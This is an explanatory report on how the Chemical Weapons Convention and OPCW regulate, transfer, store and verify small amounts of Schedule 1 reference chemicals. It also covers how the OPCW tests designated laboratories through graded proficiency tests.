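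Britain controls small amounts more closely. Anyone who wants to produce, possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, with limited exemptions for safety and medical research. In 2025 the government licensed 11 organisations to have such chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Two of them were also allowed to make the chemicals. Licence holders report their production and use to the government every year.

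Britain has only one declared Schedule 1 site, the single small-scale facility at Porton Down, a government defence laboratory. At least one of the two licensed producers, and probably both, must therefore stay under 100 g a year. The OPCW gets no declaration from a laboratory below that limit, but the British government knows what the laboratory makes and can add the amount to the national total. Inspectors have visited Porton Down every second year since 2015, most recently in 2025.

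This kind of licensing closes most of the gap below 100 g if the government is honest, but it cannot reassure another country that suspects the government itself.

### Is a reference standard for research or for protection?

Part VI lets a state make Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, but does not mention verification. A laboratory that needs a reference standard to help enforce the Convention must therefore fit its work under one of those four purposes, usually research or protection, because the other two rarely apply.

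Whether making the standard counts as research or protection determines where it may be made. For research, any laboratory can make a few milligrams without a declaration, as long as it stays below 100 g a year and obeys national law. For protection, even one milligram must be made at the single small-scale facility or the country's one other protective facility, because the 10 kg allowance for protective work has no lower threshold.

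There is a good case for classing the synthesis of a reference standard as research. A chemist who makes 10 mg of an agent, records its spectrum and sends the result to the Validation Group has produced knowledge that any State Party can use. The synthesis fits less well as protective work, which has to be "directly related" to protection. A reference standard helps to establish what is in a sample, often weeks after an attack and in another country. It protects people in the long run by making cheating riskier, but fairly indirectly.

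The opposite case is strongest when soldiers or emergency workers will depend on the result. Identifying an agent is part of defending people against it, because the right antidote and equipment depend on the agent. A military laboratory that makes 10 mg of an agent to check whether an army's detectors respond to it is plainly doing protective work. The same chemists might make another 10 mg the next day to identify samples for the OPCW, and an outsider could not tell the two vials apart.

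Negotiators probably left protective work out of the exemption because defence laboratories have the skills a weapons programme would need, and a government hiding such a programme would be likely to describe it as defensive. Other states have more reason to want inspectors in a military laboratory that makes a few grams of nerve agent than in a hospital that makes the same amount.

As worded, the exemption depends on why the chemical was made. A laboratory might make a standard for research and later lend what is left to colleagues testing gas masks. The loan would not breach the general conditions, because the chemical would still serve a permitted purpose. But if the laboratory did this regularly, it would be hard to believe that it had made the chemical only for research. A laboratory's claim to the exemption gets weaker the more uses it has in mind when it makes the chemical.

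The OPCW does not appear to have published a ruling on whether making reference standards counts as research. State declarations give some indirect evidence. Russia and Germany both have designated laboratories, but neither is among the 24 countries that the OPCW lists as having declared Schedule 1 facilities for 2026. If either country makes its own Schedule 1 standards in any quantity, it must regard that as research, because protective production would require a declaration. But they may not make any. Both reported transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2024, so their laboratories may get standards from abroad.

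British practice is just as ambiguous. The government licenses research outside Porton Down, and its single small-scale facility is inside a defence laboratory, where chemists can make a standard without having to decide how to categorise it. Several other countries may have avoided the question in the same way.

### What a defence laboratory should do

A defence laboratory in a country with a declared facility should make its standards at that facility or get them from it. If the facility is the country's single small-scale one, it may work for any of the four purposes, so it doesn't matter which of them the work is classed under. This adds little burden, since the facility already files declarations and receives inspectors, and a few more milligrams will hardly change either. If the laboratory instead treated the work as research and was wrong, the country would be in breach of the treaty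 over an amount of chemical too small to see easily.

A country without a declared facility can set one up, which requires 180 days' notice and an agreement with the OPCW, or obtain the standard from another State Party under the rules on transfers. It can also let a laboratory make the standard as research. The laboratory would then be wise to record the purpose before the synthesis, use the material only for analysis, and keep it apart from anything its colleagues use to test protective equipment. The government could also tell the OPCW about the synthesis voluntarily, since nothing in Part VI prevents a state from declaring more than it must.

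These delays would matter most after an attack with an unfamiliar agent. When laboratories analysed the Salisbury samples in 2018, the agent was not on Schedule 1, so Part VI did not restrict who could make some for comparison. Amendments that took effect in June 2020 added the agent to the schedule, so Part VI now applies. A laboratory could still start the same day if it regards the work as research, but it would need a declared facility if it regards the work as protective. The facility's plan for the year would have gone to the OPCW the previous autumn and might not include that agent.

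Part VI has no quick procedure for adding a chemical to the annual plan. Inspectors at a protective facility check that it makes only declared chemicals, so a state that needs to make another one would be wise to notify the OPCW before starting. Probably no one would object to 10 mg of an agent that had just poisoned someone, but under the treaty this depends on goodwill. Adding a chemical to Schedule 1 strengthens the ban but also slows defensive preparation.

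### How little the standards weigh

The quantities involved in verification are tiny beside the limits. At the end of 2024, 30 laboratories had OPCW designation for environmental analysis. If each made 10 mg of the same reference standard, the total would be

30 × 10 mg = 300 mg = 0.3 g

This is 0.3% of the 100 g threshold that applies to a single laboratory. Each laboratory would have used 0.01% of its own allowance.

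A laboratory needs more than one standard. If all 30 laboratories made 10 mg of each of 50 Schedule 1 chemicals, each would have 0.5 g and the group would have 15 g. The group's total is less than one-sixth of what a single laboratory could make without a declaration, if the work counts as research. If they repeated this every month, each laboratory would make 6 g a year.

These figures are illustrative, but even a laboratory that needed ten times as much of every standard would still be far below the threshold. Verification does not require an exemption as large as 100 g, and 1 g would be enough for many laboratories. Any need for a higher limit must therefore come from medical and other research.

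Weight cannot settle the dispute over purpose. A 10 mg standard is one-millionth of the 10 kg allowed at a protective facility, yet making it for protective purposes at an undeclared laboratory would break the rules. A university could make nearly ten thousand times as much for research without telling the OPCW.

### Why limit the weight, if 100 grams can kill so many?

Weight limits suit chemical weapons because the harm an agent can do rises roughly with its amount. Ten kilograms can contaminate a larger area than ten grams, and an army that wants to use the agent repeatedly needs tonnes. An inspector and a host can also agree on a weight by reading the same balance, even if they disagree about other things.

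The relationship is only rough, since it depends on the agent, the weather and how someone spreads the agent. Measurements are also imprecise. If a facility can account for 10 kg to within 0.1%, the uncertainty is 10 g, so inspectors could miss the loss of a thousand reference standards of 10 mg each. Weight limits work well for detecting a military stockpile in preparation but poorly for detecting a missing vial.

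The 100 g threshold looks generous because the lethal dose of the most toxic nerve agents is measured in milligrams, so 100 g contains, in theory, thousands of lethal doses. A small laboratory may make nearly that much every year without a visit from the OPCW. The poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury show that a small amount can kill, and can kill someone who was not the target.

A count of lethal doses overstates how many people an attacker could kill, because the attacker would have to get the right amount into each person, and most of what they released would never reach anybody. The exemption also removes only the duty to declare and the routine inspections. The chemical must still serve a permitted purpose, and making even a milligram to poison someone breaches the Convention. National licensing, as in Britain, can cover the laboratories that the OPCW does not.

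A lower threshold would also cover hospitals and universities that use small amounts for ordinary research. The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, and its inspectors would have to spend some of their time on laboratories that hold little of these chemicals.

The reply is convincing about secret military stockpiles but less so about assassination, because a government that wanted to poison one person could make all it needed in a single undeclared laboratory. Lowering the threshold would not stop this, since the government would not declare the work. Any State Party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state that it suspects of a breach, and small laboratories are not exempt. According to the OPCW, no state requested one in 2024.

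## How reference standards and samples are made, moved and stored

Laboratories often make their own reference standards, each containing a few milligrams of a chemical. According to *Advice on chemical weapons sample stability and storage* (Timperley, Forman and colleagues, 2018), designated laboratories have to be able to do this, particularly for chemicals whose spectra are in no database. The Central Analytical Database had more than 6,000 mass spectra by then, but a single entry in Schedule 2 covers an indefinite number of phosphorus compounds. The article sets out advice that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board gave the Director-General in 2016.

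### Who makes a standard and who checks it

Laboratories can buy some of the chemicals they need, and the supplier's expiry date gives a rough idea of how long those chemicals will keep. A laboratory that needs a nerve agent normally has to make it or find a government laboratory willing to supply it.

The OPCW certifies the library of spectra, but the laboratory that holds a physical standard vouches for its purity. Designated laboratories work under ISO 17025, an international quality standard for testing laboratories, which requires them to check the purity of nominally stable chemicals at least every two years. One laboratory told the Board that it checks its nerve and blister agents every month. An outside accreditor reviews the laboratory's procedures, but the Board describes no central body that certifies each vial.

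Gas chromatography can overestimate the purity of a nerve agent standard. Nerve agents react with water to form acids, which cannot pass through a gas chromatograph untreated. If a vial contains 90% agent, 8% acidic breakdown products and 2% other impurities, the instrument detects only the agent and the other impurities, so the agent appears to be 90/92, or about 98%, of the material. A chemist who relied on that figure when using the vial as a standard would report about 9% too much agent in a sample.

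The Board prefers nuclear magnetic resonance for checking purity, but one measurement is not enough, because a measurement tuned to phosphorus, for example, misses every impurity without phosphorus. Laboratories generally want agents that are more than 95% pure for research. An impure standard can still help identify a chemical, because the analyst only needs to recognise the right component, but it is a poor basis for measuring how much of the chemical was present.

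### Sending a standard to another country

Part VI of the Verification Annex lets a State Party send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another State Party, and only for one of the four purposes for which the chemical may be made. The recipient may not pass it on to a third state. Both governments must notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer. After the end of the year, each also declares the quantity, recipient and purpose of every transfer it made or received. The Secretariat can then ask about discrepancies, such as one government declaring that it sent 50 mg and the other that it received 40 mg.

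The four states outside the Convention are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel has signed the Convention but not ratified it. It gave €12,500 towards the OPCW's new laboratory building, according to the OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology*, but no State Party may send an Israeli laboratory a Schedule 1 standard, however small.

The ban on onward transfer lets the original supplier control who gets the chemical. If a British laboratory sends a standard to Germany, the German laboratory cannot forward part of it to Poland. Britain would have to send Poland a separate vial, with a new notification. This is tedious for chemists but sensible, because Britain agreed to supply only Germany, not every country Germany trusts.

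The 30-day wait caused problems early on for shipments of saxitoxin, a toxin that can build up in shellfish and paralyse people who eat them. Laboratories use tiny amounts of it in diagnostic tests, but it is on Schedule 1, so even a small medical shipment had to wait as long as a shipment of nerve agent. A hospital or public health laboratory facing an outbreak can't plan its needs a month ahead.

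In 1999 states added paragraph 5bis to Part VI, removing the waiting period for transfers of 5 mg of saxitoxin or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. The governments must still notify the Secretariat, but may do so as late as the time of the transfer. The other rules still apply, so the shipment must go to a State Party and stay there.

Verification has no similar exception. Part VI sets no general minimum quantity for the notice, so a microgram of nerve agent in a sealed vial needs the same 30 days as a kilogram. Suppose a designated laboratory asks a foreign laboratory for a standard after an attack, and both governments notify the Secretariat on 3 March. The vial cannot leave before 2 April. A laboratory that can synthesise the agent may have an answer weeks earlier, which is a good reason to require designated laboratories to be able to do so. But that requirement also means that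 more laboratories make nerve agents than would need to if transfers were quicker. An exception for a few milligrams sent to a designated laboratory would address this, and the notification could still arrive before the package.

### What the OPCW Laboratory may make or hold

The OPCW opened its own laboratory in 1996, in rented premises in Rijswijk, just outside The Hague. In 2023 the laboratory moved into the new Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which states and other donors paid for voluntarily.

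The Centre has a facility for making very small amounts of a chemical (microsynthesis). In May 2024 Adriaan Marais, a senior analytical chemist at the laboratory, told the Scientific Advisory Board that work at the facility should start by the end of the year, "initially for the synthesis of non-toxic materials". The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) records that he expected the facility to help expand the Central Analytical Database. His wording allows for the synthesis of toxic chemicals later but does not commit the laboratory to it.

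The laboratory's holdings are less clear. In 2016 the Board advised it on how to store pure scheduled chemicals for "long-term banking" and recommended keeping a collection of reference samples for forensic comparisons. The Board evidently thought the laboratory could hold such material. Timperley and colleagues also cite a draft decision of the Executive Council, from September 2014, on retaining samples of Syria's chemical weapons, and a revised draft from March 2016. These documents show interest in a permanent collection, but the drafts are not evidence that the laboratory has one. In 2024 Marais still named a repository of reference standards among the capabilities that needed attention. Neither the Board's advice nor his briefing includes an inventory.

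The OPCW's (1997) headquarters agreement with the Dutch government treats any OPCW laboratory as part of the headquarters, whoever owns the building. Inside the headquarters, OPCW regulations override conflicting Dutch law. If the government disputes a regulation, it still applies until the two sides settle the matter. Dutch officials need the Director-General's permission to enter, though the agreement presumes consent if fire protection makes entry urgent and nobody can reach the Director-General. The government may not search or seize the OPCW's samples, equipment or archives, and the archives include computer data.

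Dutch import and export restrictions do not apply to articles that the OPCW moves for official purposes. But the OPCW has no general immunity for injuries it causes, and someone injured by an OPCW accident in the Netherlands can bring a civil claim.

These provisions protect the laboratory from interference but do not limit which chemicals it may make or how much. Any such limits would have to come from elsewhere, such as the Separate Arrangement that accompanies the agreement, a Dutch licence or the Convention itself. Part VI applies to states, and the OPCW is not a state. The laboratory could make milligrams of an agent under Part VI's exemption for small amounts if it counts as a Dutch research laboratory under those rules. Otherwise, Part VI has no obvious category for it.

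The Netherlands also has a declared Schedule 1 facility. The *Facility Agreement* between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the OPCW covers inspections at the Prins Maurits Laboratory of TNO, a Dutch research organisation. TNO would be a convenient source of standards for the OPCW, but an inspection agreement is not evidence that TNO supplies them.

There is also no good evidence that the OPCW Laboratory supplies designated laboratories with standards. The OPCW does not mention doing so in its description of the Centre's work, and designated laboratories are required to make their own, which suggests that the OPCW Laboratory is not their normal source. Most of the support on record goes to the OPCW. States and designated laboratories contribute data to the database voluntarily, and Marais said that the new synthesis work would depend on collaboration with them.

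The transfer rules would complicate a central store. Suppose Finland gave the OPCW Laboratory a vial of nerve agent for distribution. If this counts as a transfer to the Netherlands, sending part of it to India would breach the ban on onward transfer. If it counts as a transfer to the OPCW alone, it is hard to reconcile with the rule that allows transfers only to another State Party. Making the standards in the Netherlands would avoid the onward-transfer problem, because the shipment to India would be the first transfer. States could also agree on a special rule for the OPCW, which would be clearer than relying on a generous reading of Part VI.

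### Why a heavier atom does not get around the schedules

Chemists often want to add a standard, called an internal standard, to the sample itself. They use an isotopically labelled version of the chemical, in which heavier isotopes replace some of the atoms. Replacing ordinary hydrogen with deuterium, for example, adds one mass unit per atom. The labelled chemical behaves almost exactly like the ordinary one, but chemists can distinguish the two with a mass spectrometer.

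The laboratory adds a known amount of the labelled chemical at the start and calculates

amount in sample = amount of labelled chemical added × (signal of ordinary chemical / signal of labelled chemical)

In an invented example, a chemist adds 50 nanograms of labelled agent to a soil sample that contains 20 nanograms of the ordinary agent. The extraction loses 40% of both, leaving 30 nanograms of labelled agent and 12 of ordinary agent. The ratio of ordinary to labelled agent is 12/30, or 0.4, and 50 × 0.4 gives the correct answer of 20 nanograms. Without the internal standard, the chemist might have reported 12.

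A labelled version of a scheduled chemical has a different Chemical Abstracts Service registry number from the one in the schedules, or no number if nobody has published work on it. Some people therefore argued that sarin with deuterium in one position belonged in Schedule 2, and that sarin with deuterium in another position was on no schedule. The second claim also relied on reading "methyl", a group of one carbon and three hydrogen atoms, as meaning ordinary hydrogen only.

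The Scientific Advisory Board rejected this reasoning in April 2016. *Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board*, by Timperley, Forman and colleagues, explains that a chemical's schedule should depend on the structure of the parent chemical, whatever isotopes it contains. The same applies to stereoisomers, which have the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space. The registry number helps people find a chemical but should not determine whether it is covered.

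The Board's strongest point is that the literal reading would let a state stockpile isotopically labelled sulfur mustard and claim to be within the rules. About 5% of the molecules in normal sulfur mustard contain a heavier form of sulfur, so the literal reading would also leave those molecules unscheduled, which nobody proposes.

A laboratory has to treat a labelled nerve agent the same way as an unlabelled one. The amount counts towards the laboratory's production limits, and sending it abroad requires the 30-day notice. By the same logic, labelled saxitoxin should qualify for paragraph 5bis. The Board also recommended adding data on labelled chemicals to the Central Analytical Database where available.

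The Board can only advise, so its advice takes effect only if governments act on it. Timperley and colleagues report that Britain changed its licensing rules in April 2017 to cover labelled versions of every chemical on Schedule 1. Britain exempted some low-risk uses, including test kits for shellfish poisoning, certain cancer treatments, and clothing or environmental samples contaminated with traces of a Schedule 1 chemical.

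Labelled agents can also contaminate evidence. If 1% of the molecules in the internal standard are unlabelled, adding 50 nanograms of it puts half a nanogram of unlabelled agent into the sample. A laboratory looking for traces of that agent would have to keep one portion of the sample free of the standard, or it could detect agent that it had added itself.

### How long standards and samples last

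The OPCW had been receiving samples from alleged attacks in Syria since 2013, and by November 2015 the Director-General wanted to know how long they would remain useful. The Board reviewed the scientific literature and sent designated laboratories a questionnaire. Nine laboratories answered, probably a minority, since the network had 24 in August 2017.

Most of the nine laboratories preferred to keep chemicals they had made in a freezer at −18 °C. They used glass or resistant plastic containers, and some sealed rarely needed material in glass ampoules under an unreactive gas. They also recommended putting each container inside a metal one with activated charcoal to absorb spills. One laboratory estimated that pure commercial chemicals keep for one year in the freezer, three in the refrigerator and five at room temperature. The estimate for the freezer is presumably shortest because the laboratory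 freezes the chemicals that decay fastest.

For evidence collected in the field, the Board recommended the following:

| Material | Storage | How long it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Swabs and wipes | Extract into a solvent as soon as possible | Analyse within one month |
| Solvent extracts | Glass, in the dark, at 4 °C | Up to one year |
| Soil, metal, paint chips and absorbent material | Sealed container under an unreactive gas at −18 °C; −80 °C may be better if damp | Up to six months |
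| Urine and plasma | Plastic container at −80 °C | Up to several years |
| Whole blood | Refrigerator at 4 °C | As long as possible, with no separate estimate |

These times refer to the original chemical. When the Board gave its advice, the OPCW Laboratory was keeping its samples at room temperature or at 4 °C, warmer than the Board recommended for soil and debris. Some evidence from Syria had therefore probably lost part of its original chemical by then, though it could still contain recognisable breakdown products.

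There is little evidence on how well dilute solutions keep. One laboratory kept the solutions it used for quantitative analysis for a month at most, because it could not tell whether a weaker signal meant that the agent had decayed or that the instrument had drifted. It also found that solutions decayed faster when opened every week. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that sealed ampoules generally preserved agents in solution better than screw-capped vials did. In the worst case it tested, a solution lost 80% of its agent in a year.

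The Board suggests dividing larger amounts into portions so that staff do not have to warm and refreeze the whole supply for each analysis. This makes chemical sense, but it produces more vials to label, count and guard.

The laboratories had no common date for destroying standards. Some kept a chemical until they finished an assignment or until it showed signs of decay, and one recommended keeping rare chemicals indefinitely because even an impure sample might help an analyst later. That argument is reasonable, particularly after the trouble laboratories had with unfamiliar nerve agents, but an old vial remains hazardous long after the person who prepared it has left. A laboratory could set a review date for each vial and destroy the contents unless someone records a reason to keep them.

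### From the site to two laboratories

An inspection sample needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who has had it. The inspected state may keep part of each sample or take a duplicate, so that it can run its own analysis if it later disputes the result. Inspectors put their own portion in a container, close it with a tamper-evident seal and record the seal's number. Each person who takes over the package signs for it and checks that the seal is intact.

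If the sample needs analysis elsewhere, the OPCW Laboratory divides it and sends portions to at least two designated laboratories. The Director-General chooses the laboratories and is primarily responsible for keeping the samples secure. The OPCW Laboratory may also send control samples, such as the one that led to the dispute over BZ after the Salisbury poisoning. The designated laboratories return any unused material to the Secretariat.

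The two laboratories are in different countries and work without knowing each other's results. The OPCW accepts that a chemical is present only if both find it. If each laboratory wrongly reports a given chemical 1% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly report it only 0.01% of the time. But if each has a 90% chance of finding a chemical that is present, both will find it only 81% of the time. The OPCW accepts more missed chemicals in order to make fewer false accusations, which is the right choice when a finding could lead to sanctions or worse.

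Dividing a sample can cause laboratories to disagree, because a lump of soil may have a droplet of agent on one side and none on the other. Extracting the agent into a solvent before dividing the sample would make the portions more alike, but both laboratories would then depend on the same extraction.

These safeguards do not justify the Board's claim that the findings of designated laboratories will "always" be scientifically accurate, because two excellent laboratories can agree about a sample that someone contaminated or mislabelled before it was first sealed. The Board's own recommendations are more cautious. They call for further work on how to store samples just after collection and during transport, and on how to handle them while dividing them.

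Delay can also make an agent harder to detect. In a hypothetical case, soil contains 80 nanograms of agent per gram, the amount halves every ten days, and the laboratory can detect 5 nanograms per gram. After 40 days the agent is at the limit of detection, and a laboratory that starts a week later may miss it. Norwegian researchers who left five agents on snow could identify only two of them after 30 days. The Board therefore treats analysis as urgent and storage as second best.

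### When a safer chemical can stand in for the agent

A laboratory can use a breakdown product as its standard instead of the agent when it is looking for that product. Sarin reacts with water to form isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which slowly turns into methylphosphonic acid. A laboratory that expects only these acids in old soil can test its method with standards of the acids, without sarin. Methylphosphonic acid is a Schedule 2 chemical, so the standard needs no 30-day notice under Part VI.

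The acids are also useful as evidence, because water does not break the bond between phosphorus and carbon in sarin and so leaves a recognisable piece of the original molecule. Timperley and colleagues compare this to working out the shape of a broken vase from its fragments. After the attack in Ghouta, Syria, in August 2013, United Nations investigators found sarin in the soil together with both acids and an impurity from sarin production, and each finding supported the others.

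Methylphosphonic acid on its own is weaker evidence, because several nerve agents produce it. After a 2017 attack in Khan Shaykhun, also in Syria, the OPCW's investigators concluded that someone had used sarin "or a sarin-like" substance. Isopropyl methylphosphonic acid is more informative because it keeps the part of the molecule that distinguishes sarin from many related agents. An analyst who has to identify the exact agent should look for the least degraded fragment and, if possible, the agent itself.

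Testing a method on a breakdown product does not show that it would detect the intact agent, because the two may need different preparation. The agent may pass through a gas chromatograph untreated, while an acid breakdown product must be derivatised first. Some breakdown products are also dangerous, such as one product of VX that is highly toxic.

If the laboratory needs the agent, a dilute solution is often enough. It contains the same molecules as the pure chemical, so it gives the same retention time and mass spectrum. A 10 mg standard diluted to 10 nanograms per millilitre would fill a million one-millilitre vials. Dropping one of them would be much less dangerous than dropping the original, though the contents are still legally a Schedule 1 chemical.

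Dilute solutions are better suited to identifying chemicals than to other work. Nuclear magnetic resonance needs more material than mass spectrometry, and researchers testing a protective suit need to know how it withstands concentrated agent. A laboratory measuring an exact amount also has to keep checking the solution, or make it fresh, because its concentration may have changed since it was labelled.

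## How laboratories are tested on samples with undisclosed contents

A laboratory can have pure standards and the full database and still name the wrong chemical. The OPCW therefore tests laboratories with samples whose contents it does not disclose to them. It trusts a laboratory with real evidence only after three good results in a row. The OPCW (2025) says it runs separate test programmes for environmental samples, such as soil, and biomedical samples, such as blood plasma, and a laboratory may enter either or both. A third programme, for toxins, is still being trialled.

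### From nomination to result

In July 2025 the OPCW (2025) called for nominations for its 58th environmental test and asked newcomers to contact its laboratory early. The governments of 25 states nominated 32 laboratories. The OPCW (2026) reported that 25 of these took the test for a grade, 5 took it as an ungraded trial, and the other 2 helped to run it.

One of the two helpers, a South Korean defence laboratory, prepared the samples by adding chosen chemicals. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) prepared the samples for the 56th test. According to Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, Dstl also helped design scenarios that simulated the investigation of a suspected chemical weapons release.

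Participants learn the scenario but not which chemicals to expect. They have 15 days from opening the first sample to report the result, and a Dstl scientist described working weekends and long hours to finish. The OPCW says the test also covers how the laboratory processes the samples and documents the chain of custody.

The OPCW's performance criteria, which the Conference adopted in 1997, require a laboratory to report the name and structural formula of each chemical it finds, and the registry number if there is one. The laboratory must also describe any departure from the prescribed procedures, leave out irrelevant chemicals, and supply enough data to support each identification. It does not have to measure how much of each chemical is present.

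The second helper, a Spanish laboratory, evaluated the reports. The OPCW discussed the preliminary results with participants on 10 February 2026, then gave them two weeks to comment and state whether they accepted their grades. It published the final results on 19 March.

### The grades and the penalty for a false positive

| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | The laboratory identified every added chemical, with sufficient data |
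| B | It identified all but one |
| C | It missed at least two, but identified more than it missed |
| D | It identified fewer than half |
| F | It reported a false positive |

A false positive is a reported chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there. A laboratory that reports even one fails the test, however many chemicals it identified correctly.

Because of the words "could not have formed there", a laboratory is not penalised for correctly reporting a breakdown product. In the sixth test, one added chemical was no longer in the samples, and the OPCW (2000) gave an A to two laboratories that found its direct breakdown product. None of the 20 laboratories it scored had identified all the added chemicals with the required data.

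The penalty discourages guessing. Suppose a laboratory has confirmed six chemicals out of seven and suspects what the seventh is. If it reports the seventh with good supporting data, a correct answer turns a B into an A and a wrong one turns it into an F. With a probability *p* of being right, reporting is worthwhile only if

*p* × (benefit of an A over a B) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of an F over a B)

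If the cost is nine times the benefit, the laboratory should be more than 90% sure before it reports the chemical.

### How a laboratory gains and loses designation

A laboratory that wants to analyse real samples needs accreditation under ISO 17025 for work on chemical warfare agents. It must have taken at least three of the last five proficiency tests, and its three most recent grades must include at least two A's and nothing below a B. Once designated, it must normally take a test every calendar year. Similar requirements apply to biomedical laboratories, under the Conference and Council decisions cited in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024).

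A laboratory can therefore miss only one chemical in three tests. If each test has seven chemicals, it needs 20 out of 21. Suppose it has a 95% chance of getting each one right and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of meeting the standard is

0.95²¹ + 21 × 0.05 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.72

At 98% per chemical, the chance rises to about 93%. Even a very good laboratory will occasionally fall short through bad luck, so it makes sense that the OPCW can suspend a designation instead of withdrawing it. The Director-General stops sending real samples to a laboratory whose designation is suspended or withdrawn, but the laboratory may do other work for the OPCW.

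In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated environmental laboratories, but 4 were suspended, so it could send real samples to 25. In November 2024 it had 30 designated environmental laboratories in 25 states and 18 biomedical laboratories in 14 states, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025).

Only four of the 29 grade records clearly fall short of the standard, so these probably belong to the suspended laboratories. The four laboratories are the Indian Institute of Chemical Technology, a Japanese army chemical school, and one laboratory each in Poland and Romania. The Romanian laboratory has improved from a D to a C to a B, and would meet the standard again with two more A's. The OPCW (2025) ran its 57th test from April to August 2025 and its 58th from October 2025 to March 2026. If it keeps to this timetable, the Romanian laboratory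 could meet the standard again in March 2027 at the earliest.

The Polish laboratory got a C in the 57th test and took the 58th on a trial basis. In the 58th it identified all seven chemicals but received no grade, so the C will remain among its three most recent grades until it has taken three more graded tests. Taking the test as a trial removed the risk of another bad grade but probably delayed the laboratory's recovery by several months.

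The OPCW allows some exceptions to the annual test. Laboratories in Belgium, France and Germany neither took the 58th test nor helped to run it, but they have grades marked "A1" for it, presumably because of such an exception.

### What laboratories found and missed

The most recent results in the three programmes with published grades are:

| | 58th environmental test | 10th biomedical test | Second trial toxin test |
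|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2025 to March 2026 | February to August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Sample preparation | South Korean laboratory | French laboratory | OPCW Laboratory |
| Evaluation | Spanish laboratory | Dutch laboratory | OPCW Laboratory |
| Added chemicals | 7 | 4 | 1 (ricin) |
| Laboratories graded, excluding helpers | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| A | 12 | 22 | 21 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 3 |
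| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Fewer than half the participants in the environmental test got an A, but 11 of the 14 designated laboratories that took it for a grade did. The other three, the Indian, Japanese and Romanian laboratories whose earlier grades had fallen short, each got a B. The 11 laboratories without designation got one A, five B's, three C's and two D's. Designation therefore seems to be a good guide to performance, though this is partly circular because laboratories keep it by doing well in these tests.

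Laboratories lost most of their marks for weak evidence. The 25 laboratories had seven chemicals each to identify, and 28 of the 175 possible identifications earned no credit. In 23 of those 28 cases, the laboratory had reported the right chemical but had not supplied enough data. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven correctly and got credit for none of them. An identification without supporting data would be of little use to the OPCW if the accused state disputed it.

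One chemical, N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, accounted for 9 of the 28 misses. The nine laboratories that missed it had all reported it, but with insufficient data. It was the only chemical that a Malaysian defence laboratory got right in the test.

The biomedical test used A-230 and A-232, two of the nerve agents known as Novichoks, and the acid breakdown product of each. The OPCW (2025) reported that 22 of 24 laboratories identified all four chemicals. This is substantial progress since 2018, when the OPCW's advisers found no verifiable data on methods of detecting such agents.

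A Moroccan police laboratory got the F in that test. It found none of the four chemicals and reported two that were not there. It later took the 58th environmental test on a trial basis and identified all seven chemicals. Skill with one kind of sample evidently does not guarantee skill with the other, which supports having separate designations.

According to the OPCW (2026), no laboratory reported a false positive in the ricin test, though three withdrew after receiving the samples. Participation was voluntary and did not affect designation. The OPCW had already held seven exercises and one trial test on toxins since 2016, and it intends to make the test official eventually.

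### How little of the agent a test needs

None of the seven chemicals in the 58th environmental test was a nerve or blister agent. One of them, thiodiglycol, forms when sulfur mustard reacts with water. Test preparers can use such chemicals because investigators often have to work from breakdown products in real cases.

Two of the four samples in the biomedical test did contain the agents themselves. The OPCW has not published the concentrations, but a body fluid sample needs only a trace. As a hypothetical example, if the preparer sent each of 30 laboratories 2 millilitres of plasma containing 10 nanograms of agent per millilitre, the agent would total 600 nanograms, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount in a single 10 mg reference standard.

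Ricin is on Schedule 1, so the toxin test could not use an unlisted chemical in its place. But ricin was the only toxin in the test, and one laboratory prepared all the samples, which limited how many places needed a stock of it for the test.

A participant may also need its own reference standard to confirm its result. The standards in participants' freezers probably contain far more agent than the test samples, so keeping the samples weak removes only part of the risk.

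Shipping Schedule 1 chemicals across borders normally requires 30 days' notice. On 30 October 2025, the OPCW (2025) announced that samples for the 11th biomedical test should leave Britain on 27 February 2026. If governments treat these shipments as transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, they have plenty of time to send the notices in those four months.

### Why the OPCW publishes the answers

After each test, the OPCW publishes the names of the added chemicals and what each laboratory missed. A laboratory that made a mistake cannot take the next test until it sends the OPCW a report explaining the cause and what it has done about it, which would be hard to write without knowing the right answer.

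The contents of the samples have to stay secret only until every participant has submitted its report. Publishing them after that does little damage because the next test uses new samples. Developers who reuse the questions in an AI benchmark, by contrast, have to keep them secret.

Past answers still help laboratories prepare, because some chemicals come up again. *A review of spiking chemicals* (Norman and Johnson, 2017) covers the first 40 tests and identifies the chemicals that preparers used more than once. Norman and Johnson wrote that they intended to show laboratories the range of chemicals to consider when developing their methods, not to offer an easy way to pass.

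This kind of training to the test is mostly harmless, because a laboratory that can find every chemical on the list has learned much of what the OPCW wants it to know. It still has to find the right chemicals in an unfamiliar sample and supply the data. It cannot guess by reporting the whole list, because one false positive means an F.

A laboratory could prepare only for chemicals that have appeared in earlier tests. Test preparers can expose this by including one new chemical each time. A laboratory that always missed the new chemical would get a B at best, and a laboratory with two B's in three tests can't keep its designation in good standing.

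### When the examiners are also candidates

A laboratory that prepares samples or evaluates reports for a test cannot also take it, so the OPCW grades that work instead. Both laboratories that assisted with the 58th test received an A, which counts towards designation. According to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States earned three of its A's over 11 years by evaluating other laboratories' reports.

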